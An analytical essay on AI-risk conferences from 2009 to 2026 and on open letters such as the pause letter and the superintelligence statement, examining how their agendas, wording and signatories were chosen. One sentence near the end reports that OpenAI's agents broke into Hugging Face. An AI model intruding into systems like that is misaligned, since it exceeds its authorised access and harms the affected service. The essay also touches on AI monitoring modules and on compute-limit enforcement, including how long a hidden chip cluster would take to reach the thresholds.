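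The subgroup started from public fears and science fiction plots. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to practical, shorter-term challenges. In Entman's terms, the problem was largely public anxiety, its cause was novels, films and futurists, and the remedy was for experts to explain their views. The panellists also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

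The chairs didn't say how many participants dissented from the view they described as held "overall". Their summary of the other two subgroups is more specific. One discussed privacy, systems that can explain their reasoning, and malicious software that might learn about its victims and act in secret. The chairs knew of no real case of such software. The other subgroup discussed who is liable when an autonomous system causes damage, and how people are affected when machines appear to care about them. The summary doesn't mention jobs or wages.

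Horvitz and Selman drew only a limited comparison with the biologists' 1975 meeting at Asilomar. They chose the site mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and also for its associations with the social responsibility of scientists. "However, the symbolism stops there," they wrote. The biologists had faced a sudden new power and a moratorium, whereas AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

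The panel met in private but still did not control its message. In July 2009, The New York Times ran a story headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", close to the opposite of what the chairs reported in August.

Five years later, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) described a Stanford programme that grew out of the panel, with a new study every five years. This time Horvitz added the replacement of human work to the topics, and asked whether people might lose control of AI and what research would help. He still expected the harm from delays in using good AI systems to outweigh the concerns people had raised, but he wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

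Horvitz later co-wrote the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion. The paper treats an explosion as a possibility, and the 2009 panel had called for more study, so the paper does not prove the panel wrong. The panel's advice to reassure people is harder to defend. The panellists were confident partly because progress in their field had been slow, and it was about to speed up.

### Why researchers' views shifted

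In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico conference, Selman tried to explain the change. He recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and the panel had found them "too alarmist". By 2015, he thought a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

The main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear. For more than 50 years researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply information about the system's surroundings, but nothing did so reliably. Even Stanley, a driverless car from 2005, "drove around 'blind'". Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to those methods, which made many other parts of the field more useful.

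Much of the improvement came from deep neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing on an unprecedented scale. Selman noted that the field had not predicted the advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. Expert opinion in 2009 was therefore a poor guide to what came next.

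He did not think the remaining problems were trivial. One example was a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A reader knows at once that the table was Styrofoam, but in 2015 it was an open question whether a machine could work this out. Language models now handle such sentences easily.

His evidence for the shift in opinion was his own impression of his colleagues, and part of the change between the two meetings came from who was invited. Only five of the 25 people on the 2009 panel appear in the Puerto Rico photograph, which also shows Bostrom, Vinge and Yudkowsky, who had been worried all along. Some researchers had changed their minds, but nobody surveyed the same group twice to separate that effect from the change in guest list.

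Selman did not claim that researchers agreed on a response. He noted that the experiments in 1975 posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, and that physical containment did much to address them. He thought AI researchers could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder, because the same methods recognise faces and steer ordinary cars. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors the first. This moved the discussion from whether to worry to what to research, which suited a conference about to receive a research budget.

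### Puerto Rico, 2015: no press, then a letter and $10 million

The Future of Life Institute kept the press out of the conference to allow "candid and constructive" discussion, and barred attendees from sharing one another's statements without permission. It called this the Chatham House Rule, although the usual version lets people repeat what they heard if they don't identify the speaker. Company employees, who might have said little in front of reporters, had helped to plan the event. The 11 members of the scientific organising committee included three founders of Google-owned DeepMind and a research director at Google, as well as Horvitz and Selman.

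Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, supported the conference, as did two organisations he had co-founded, FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He also spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion.

That session had a neutral title, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", but a less neutral description. The description covered the likely outcomes if an explosion happened and how to make a good outcome more probable, but not how likely an explosion was. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk gave the talks, and the named panellists included Vinge and Yudkowsky. Robin Hanson, who had argued at length against Yudkowsky's account of an abrupt takeoff, was at the conference, but the programme lists him on the economics panel.

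For the session on law, the organisers asked how legislation could "best protect the AI industry and consumers". They said that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers would get 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. This presents liability as an obstacle to saving lives, and a lawyer for crash victims would have worded the question differently. The organisers did also ask who should be liable when things go wrong, and the panel included David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, as well as Google's general counsel.

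Soon afterwards, FLI released an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The BBC, the Financial Times and many others covered it, according to *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015). Musk gave FLI $10 million for a research programme, which opened for applications on 22 January, 17 days after the conference ended.

The money gave the conference a lasting effect that a statement alone would probably not have had. In January 2017 grant-holders presented their work at a two-day workshop, with talks on getting AI to learn human values, verifying and controlling it, governance and education. No session was about employment, though economists had been eligible to apply for grants. The speakers included Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi and Selman, who had all sat on the 2015 organising committee. Some of the people who chose the conference's topics therefore later received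 money to work on them. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and is not evidence of favouritism.

### Asilomar, 2017: what a 90 percent rule keeps out

FLI held its next conference straight after the workshop, with a smaller organising committee that still included Horvitz, Selman and Russell. Musk and Tallinn were now both sponsors and speakers. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) explains that the organisers relied on what they called a "FrieNDA", a pun on non-disclosure agreement, and published recordings of most talks once the speakers had approved them. Outsiders can therefore check much more of this meeting than of the other two.

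The Asilomar conference's main product was a list of 23 principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers made it. They collected opinions from existing reports and condensed them into a draft by looking for overlap. They surveyed the guests before the conference and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added some principles and sometimes produced several competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the guests on every version and kept only those that at least 90% supported. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes the aim as finding "what basic principles we could all agree on".

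If the 156 people on the published list all voted, a principle needed 141 votes to reach 90%, and 16 objectors could defeat it. A proposal for compulsory outside audits of AI companies, for example, would have failed with 130 guests in favour and 26 against. At least a dozen guests worked for Google or DeepMind, judging by the programme and the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), so the staff of a single corporate group nearly had enough votes for a veto. Nothing suggests that they voted together, but a drafter who wants 90% approval has to avoid alienating such a group.

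A rule like this favours sentences that people can support for different reasons. Under the "Capability Caution" principle, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there was no consensus. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, took this to mean that researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the wording but said "this principle bothers me", because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. Both men's positions counted as support in the survey, and readers of the finished list could not see that they disagreed.

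Demands on particular people are also hard to get approved. One principle was that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", with no mention of who should avoid it or how. Two years earlier, Selman had thought AI researchers could agree on an outright ban on lethal drones. FLI did not list the rejected versions in its account of the process, so it is unclear whether participants ever voted on a ban.

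The high threshold helped by keeping out predictions that superintelligence was near and by making the result hard to dismiss as a fringe opinion. FLI made use of this in March 2023, when its open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems quoted one of the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar principles, that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance. The guests had endorsed that general principle six years earlier but had never voted on a pause, which some would have opposed. LeCun, who gave a talk at Asilomar, is against slowing development.

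### Blue and Hogan's critique

Blue and Hogan argue that FLI used the prestige of the 1975 Asilomar conference for its own purposes. They say FLI's conference promoted longtermism (the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now), shut out the public, and helped the industry keep control of how society governs AI.

The first charge is partly right. The critics consider the principles an early model for many later lists of AI ethics, so the choice of subjects mattered well beyond Asilomar. They are also right that discrimination, surveillance and working conditions were already well documented and that no session was devoted to any of them. But they describe the conference as focused on existential risk, though only one of its four main sessions was about superintelligence. They also say that much of the programme concerned ways to get around regulation, but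 the session on law was about how to make legal systems and treaties fairer and help them "keep pace with AI". The 2015 question about protecting the industry would have been better evidence for that claim.

The charge of exclusion is stronger, although some of the details are wrong. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, but the published list has 156 names and lacks only a few known speakers, such as Demis Hassabis. They may have confused guests with signatories, since CSER reported that more than 1,500 people had signed the principles. The mistake weakens their own argument, because a smaller gathering is more exclusive. They also name Meredith Whittaker among the critics who were conspicuously absent, but FLI lists her, then still a Google employee, as a guest. Kate Crawford, another critic of the industry, sat on a panel about law. They list the Distributed AI Research Institute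 as missing too, but it did not exist until 2021.

A few critics attended, but the public had no say over the agenda. Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union each had somebody on the policy panel. The panel on work and income, which was about how to automate "without leaving people lacking income or purpose", included people from Google, DeepMind, Baidu and LinkedIn and several professors, but nobody from a trade union. People without an invitation could watch the videos and sign the finished principles.

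Blue and Hogan quote Berg's own warning about industry control. In 2008 he wrote that scientists from publicly funded institutions should find common cause with the public early, and that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". By that standard, it may already have been too late for AI in 2017. The biology of the 1970s had commercial ties too, since the first patent on the new methods helped to found an industry. The principle on personal data illustrates Blue and Hogan's concern. It gave people rights over "the data they generate" but, Blue and Hogan point out, did not cover data that companies collect about them. That gap would suit an advertising company, though nobody has shown that companies asked for it.

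The organisers had good reasons for relying on developers. People who build AI systems know how those systems fail and can change how they build them. Researchers had ignored earlier warnings partly because they came from outsiders, so a warning endorsed by leading researchers was more likely to influence their colleagues. CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, attended and praised the "strong leadership from the AI community". Some company scientists would probably have stayed away from a public hearing.

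This is a good case for inviting developers, but a weaker one for letting them and their funders set the agenda. Knowing how a system works doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk other people should bear, or whether a lost job matters more than a faster diagnosis. Even on technical forecasts, where expertise should help most, the experts of 2009 missed the importance of neural networks. The comparison with 1975 is least convincing on enforcement. The biologists' recommendations became guidelines for public grants within about a year, whereas the Asilomar principles were voluntary and much of the research they addressed took place in companies that didn't need grants.

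### What has replaced them by 2026

By 2026 the small expert retreat had lost its central place to larger and more political gatherings. The one most like an ordinary academic meeting is the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit founded in 2024. Its president is Stuart Russell, according to Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*; he was formerly one of FLI's organisers. The first conference, in Paris in February 2025, was free, and the association invited journalists and civil society as well as researchers and companies. Entry was by invitation, but people could request one by submitting a statement of interest or a proposal for a talk, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The organisers still chose the guests, but this process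 let them hear from people outside their existing network. The second conference, a year later, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026).

In July 2026 the Vatican, too, hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war, which ended with the signing of a declaration, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026).

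In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held another closed meeting, but with different guests. It brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, and they did not know who else was coming until they walked in, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The guest list in FLI's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) includes AI safety groups, the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the conservative Heritage Foundation, clergy, and a mother who lost her son to a viral social media challenge. Musk had sponsored the 2017 conference, but this time FLI deliberately left out leading industry figures such as him and Altman, FLI's Emilia Javorsky said, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

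The text changed along with the guests. The draft of what became the Pro-Human AI Declaration called for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. It also gave people rights over their data in AI training sets and over what companies infer from it, which fills much of the gap that Blue and Hogan found in the 2017 principle. The rule for agreement was looser too, because signatories only had to agree "with the spirit" of the principles, so a demand could stay in even if some of them disliked it. Nobody tested the effects of the new guests and the new rule separately, and even the 2017 guests would have had more reason to make demands in response to the AI systems of 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference as a founder of DeepMind, later signed the declaration.

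The public has a larger role than in 2017, but FLI asked Americans what they thought of the principles only after it had written the preamble and convened the meeting. The most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI, got 83% support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026). That would not have been enough under the Asilomar rule. The institute also set aside up to $8 million for an advertising campaign to win public support.

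On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, a one-day event for more than 650 leaders and advocates by its own count. It was meant to get Congress to move faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Stan (2026) in *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI*. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, thought legislation would take too long and wanted executive action and a ban on China getting American chips. The two men could disagree in public and still serve the organisers' aim of showing politicians that worry about AI crosses party lines, whereas at Asilomar in 2017 the organisers would have had to find a sentence that both could accept. Shepard and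 Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, saw little sign that the government was about to act.

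## Open letters: how wording, signatories and demands are chosen

People who would not otherwise work together may still sign the same open letter. The organisers write a text, ask well-known people to sign it, publish it, and then usually invite everyone else to sign too. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised four of the best-known letters about AI, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised another.

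FLI's first letter, in January 2015, supported the research agenda of Russell and colleagues and called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". In March 2023 FLI asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Two months later CAIS published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. FLI released the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, and it joined a coalition of other groups to release *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026.

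### How organisers put a letter together

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the pause letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits that work on AI, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. Unlike the guests at Asilomar in 2017, they could not amend the text.

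The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. A reader who worried about any one of these had a reason to sign. The letter's demand was narrower. It called on all AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. It also quoted OpenAI's own view that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and responded that "that point is now."

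"Pause Giant AI Experiments" did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI later suggested that the amount of computation used in training was a good measure of power, but it didn't specify a limit.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that FLI approached hundreds of researchers and people in the industry weeks before publication. The most famous names made the headlines. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories and led with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Somebody shared the letter on social media too early, and people maliciously added false names to it. FLI's usual checks include confirming each signatory's email address, filtering out duplicates and having a person review the name, as the Future of Life Institute (2016) explained for its first letter. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has also contacted the person directly or found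 a public declaration.

Signature totals are not very reliable. Struckman and Kupiec put the pause letter's total at over 50,000 within two months, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) page showed 31,810 in August 2026. The larger number may have included names that FLI had not yet checked. The superintelligence statement had 15,000 signatures on its first day and almost 65,000 within weeks, according to FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. In July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but by August FLI's main website showed 134,015. None of these totals shows what share of readers signed, because nobody counts the people who read a letter and decline to sign it.

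Some of the dates on FLI's pages are misleading too. The page for the 2015 letter is dated October, but *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on 11 January. The press release for the superintelligence statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is dated 27 March 2026, five months after the actual release on 22 October 2025.

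| Letter | Length | Danger named | Demand | Addressed to | Early signatories | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | About 450 words | "Potential pitfalls" | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Researchers, by implication | Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers | 11,251 |
| Pause, March 2023 | Nearly 600 words | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement of humanity, loss of control | No training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | AI companies, then governments | Over 1,100, including Musk and Wozniak | 31,810 |
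| Extinction, May 2023 | 22 words | Extinction | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Nobody in particular | AI scientists and the heads of three leading companies | Hundreds in the first week |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | 30 words and a context note | Economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, possible extinction | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody in particular | Over 1,000 scientists, politicians, clergy and entertainers | 71,390 or 134,015 |
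| Pro-Human AI, March 2026 | About 800 words | Replacement of people, concentrated power | 33 principles | Mostly lawmakers and AI companies | Unions, faith groups, campaigners, politicians | 908 people and 313 organisations |

### Breadth and commitment

Every claim in a text gives somebody a reason not to sign. If people sign only when they accept every claim, and each claim independently puts off 5% of potential signatories, a text with $n$ claims keeps a share of $0.95^n$. That is 95% with one claim, 77% with five and 18% with 33. Real objections overlap, so the true losses would be smaller. Still, drafters who want signatures from people this careful should make fewer claims.

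The one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", followed by a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS omitted how likely extinction is, when it might happen, whether misuse or loss of control would cause it, who should act, and what they should do. People who put the risk at 1% can therefore sign it alongside people who put it at 50%. Sam Altman, who had not signed the pause letter, signed this one with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Fortune (2023) noted that the statement proposed no concrete action that could limit the AI leaders' future options. Even this wording put some people off. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed, but leaders from Meta did not, according to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

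A short statement that committed its signatories to little suited CAIS's aim. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to "open up discussion". An engineer afraid of looking foolish could now point to Hinton, Bengio and three chief executives. A detailed policy would have lost some of those signatories without making the concern more respectable.

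The headline of the CAIS press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", made a stronger claim than the statement the signatories had endorsed, because it compared the risks themselves rather than their priority. Somebody who thought AI much less likely than nuclear war to kill everybody, but far more neglected, could have agreed with the statement and rejected the headline.

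The 2015 letter was longer but committed its signatories to almost as little. The only danger it mentioned was "potential pitfalls", which could mean anything from a car crash to human extinction. The signatories agreed that research on making AI do what people want was important and timely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yann LeCun and Jensen Huang all signed it, though they now disagree about nearly every question of AI policy.

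FLI's more specific demand in 2023 put off people on both sides. Some thought a pause unnecessary or impossible, while Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. The words "at least" probably persuaded some others who wanted a longer halt to sign. Gebru and her co-authors publicly objected to the letter's description of AI systems as "digital minds." In July 2026, staff at the frontier companies went back to softer wording. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thinks more of them could sign because the letter used the word "pacing" and did not spell out the threats.

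The Pro-Human AI Declaration is the longest of the five texts, yet a very broad coalition signed it. Signatories had to agree only with its "spirit", so a longer list of principles can attract more people. Each group needs to find only a few principles it cares about and none it can't tolerate. Unions could look to shared prosperity and democratic control over changes to work, churches to the protection of families and faith communities, and parents' groups to several principles on children.

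Broad support for a declaration is weak evidence of support for any one item in it. The AFL-CIO's technology institute endorsed the declaration and attached its own statement. In it, the institute backed the spirit of the principles and their five headings, added eight policies, such as stronger bargaining rights, and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. The statement does not mention superintelligence, which the declaration would prohibit.

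Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), the public version of the declaration, reduces the 33 principles to five slogans, including "Keep Humans in Charge" and "No Concentration of Power". People who sign it see the prohibition only if they follow a link to the full text. Ekō hopes for a million signatures. On another page, it introduces *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* by attacking "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman", though Musk paid for FLI's research programme in 2015.

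### Why experts signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses, as well as nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions (26%). They interviewed 21 of the respondents, and the others filled in online forms. The respondents lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

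Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe any signatory expected one. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had also signed the 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

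They signed because they wanted the letter to have an effect. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was trying to reach regulators and said a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Others hoped to get the public's attention. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, said "you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this", but he found that on average it matched his beliefs.

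If most people sign the way Rosman does, the $0.95^n$ calculation is wrong about them. They decide based on whether they like the letter's overall direction, and may accept a lot of text they think is false rather than refuse to sign over a single claim. Long letters would then attract signatures more easily than the calculation implies, but the signatures would be less informative.

All the respondents agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and none wanted to leave AI entirely to the market, but they agreed on little else. Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, a software specialist, thought nobody could safely develop any system more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. Vardi, Phillip Isola of MIT and an anonymous respondent mentioned, with varying degrees of certainty, regulating advanced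 AI the way nuclear and biological weapons are regulated. Andrew Barto wanted strong rules for industry that would leave research alone. Three years later he co-wrote the paper on an intelligence explosion.

Many of the respondents worried most about problems that already existed or were close, including convincing falsehoods, people becoming attached to chatbots, fraud with cloned voices, lost jobs and the power of large companies. Gebru and her co-authors had accused FLI of neglecting similar harms, while FLI had replied to critics that it found present harms "deeply concerning". Signatories and critics therefore disagreed partly about whether this letter was a good way to draw attention to problems that both recognised.

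The study can't show what share of all signatories disagreed with the text. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a university course, without peer review, and chose people whom FLI had approached early, especially those at their own university. People with an unusual reason for signing may also have been more eager to explain themselves. But even a few cases like Vardi's show that a signature is poor evidence of what the signatory believes. FLI conceded in 2023 that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent". The list was therefore not a reliable count of experts who feared for civilisation, though some news reports treated it as one.

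### From AI researchers to pastors and politicians

The first signatories of the 2015 letter were nearly all specialists. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists the president of AAAI, Microsoft's director of research, all three founders of DeepMind and half a dozen other Google staff. By the time Russell and colleagues published the letter in AI Magazine, nearly 7,000 people had signed it, including many of AAAI's elected fellows. The specialists who signed were well placed to judge the letter's central claim, that researchers could already do useful work on making AI safer, and they would have to do that work themselves.

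Besides AI scientists, CAIS brought in philosophers, climate scientists, specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, to sign its May 2023 statement. A climate scientist may know a lot about how governments handle a global risk, but has no special knowledge of whether AI poses one.

FLI recruited signatories for the superintelligence statement from far beyond the universities. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore, the pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the musician will.i.am. Five months later, organisations also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Hardin lists the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive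 Democrats of America among them.

An evangelical leader's signature is evidence that some voters would support doing something about superintelligence, and that this support crosses party lines. A politician may find that more useful than evidence that superintelligence would escape human control, which the signature doesn't provide. Religious leaders and union officials also have a better claim to speak on the statement's second condition, public buy-in, than on its first, scientific consensus. Computer scientists have no special authority over how much risk the public should accept or what work is for. Including such a mixture of signatories makes a letter somewhat less persuasive as expert testimony but shows broader political support.

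In FLI's press release, Max Tegmark, then its president, said that 95% of Americans were against a race to superintelligence and that experts wanted a ban. The 95% figure seems to come from a poll in which 5% supported the existing lack of regulation, so it would include people who were unsure and people who only wanted ordinary rules. In the same poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, which is still a strong result for FLI. The signatories include many experts, but FLI invited people who already agreed, so the list can't show what experts in general think.

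Newer letters use other kinds of authority. The economists' statement released through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) still relied on professional standing, but Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, from autumn 2026, relied on the popularity of the online video creators who lead it. They have more than 300 million subscribers and call for a global slowdown "alongside a chorus of experts". CAIS is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, and the form asks for a postcode so that the organisers can send each signature to the signatory's representative.

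An open letter can also unite people who disagree about how dangerous AI is by criticising one company's conduct. In November 2026 *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and racing to build self-improving AI. Its signatories included Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Guillaume Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos and campaigns for faster AI development; and Gary Marcus, who thinks talk of the end of the world has done harm.

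### What a prohibition would prohibit

When the superintelligence statement came out, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that it gave no details on how to carry out a moratorium, which would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The Center for AI Safety reported the exchange in its newsletter.

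The text leaves a lot open. The context note describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most", a lower bar. A company can't know in advance whether its next training run will meet either definition. It is also unclear which activity would be illegal, who would enforce the rule, how many scientists make a "broad" consensus, and whether a poll or a vote would establish public buy-in. In October 2025 the first condition required scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done safely", but the Pro-Human AI Declaration requires them to agree only that it "can be done safely". One laboratory might show that it can while another went ahead without taking the same care.

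Stuart Russell, who signed both texts, said in the press release that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He said it would simply make developers take adequate precautions with a technology that they themselves think could well cause human extinction. This is a reasonable reading of the first condition. Regulators don't let airlines carry passengers in uncertified aircraft, and few people would call that a ban on flying. But it doesn't account for the second condition, which would keep the prohibition in place if most of the public didn't want a system, even if every scientist agreed it was safe. FLI's newsletter told readers that people had signed "to Ban the Development of Superintelligence", so supporters could choose either interpretation.

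Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, show how much a prohibition might involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence. It limits the total number of arithmetic operations that anybody may use to train a model:

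- Above $10^{24}$ operations, training is illegal.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, developers need approval and the coalition monitors them.
- Below $10^{22}$, there are no restrictions on the scale of training.

These limits are low. By the report's estimates, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, four times the legal maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit so far below superintelligence because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computation every year, which is also why they would restrict some research on algorithms.

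The coalition would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips from the factory onwards and inspecting the places that use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip does about $10^{15}$ useful operations per second, a hidden cluster of 16 could reach $10^{22}$ operations, the level at which training requires approval, in about a week. It would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$, the level at which training is banned.

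Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the halt might have to last for decades, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They also think the halt has to be global. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In 2023, FLI had assured critics that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up.

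The October statement does not commit its signatories to this plan, and a prohibition could take other forms. But the report makes Alexander's defence look weaker, because working out the details later is a good approach only if the coalition holds together once they are settled. Someone who signed with Russell's safety requirement in mind might well object to inspectors in data centres and limits on what computer scientists may study.

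### What the letters achieved

Companies kept training larger models in 2023 despite FLI's call for a pause, and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the letter had not slowed the industry. Reiner suspected that companies had slowed down a little but acknowledged that it was impossible to know. No government has enacted the prohibition that FLI called for in 2025. CAIS made few specific demands, so nobody could say whether it succeeded.

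The 2015 letter is the exception. It asked for research, and within weeks $10 million from Musk was available to fund some of it. Many of the signatories could do the work themselves, without a government's permission or a competitor's cooperation. The pause required rival companies to give up an advantage at the same time, and each had reason to doubt that the others would. Whether a demand is likely to be met depends as much on who has to meet it as on how modest it is.

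The letters may have made it less embarrassing to voice fears about AI in public. In 2009 the AAAI panel had treated fear of runaway AI largely as something for experts to calm. By the end of May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a sentence about extinction, which officials later quoted. In September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination, according to Aguirre (2026) in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Days later several heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". FLI wanted more, and in his reply, *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called for immediate limits on using AI to improve itself.

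It is hard to say how much the letters led politicians to talk about control, because other events could also have done so. OpenAI released GPT-4 about two weeks before the pause letter, and millions of people had been trying ChatGPT for months. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. FLI pointed out in 2023 that UNESCO had used FLI's letter to press governments on AI ethics, and that a campaign group had asked American regulators to stop new GPT releases in the same week. The UNESCO example is better evidence of influence because it involved the letter directly, whereas the complaint to regulators might have happened anyway.

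The extinction statement offers the clearest evidence that an open letter affected debate, because the chief executives' signatures were themselves a public act that CAIS had asked for. Fortune's writer saw a drawback, since the statement directed attention to long-term risks and away from propaganda and bias. Several of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed would have understood this complaint. Vardi signed the pause letter because he wanted action on a "clear and present danger", but his name helped publicise a text about losing control of civilisation.

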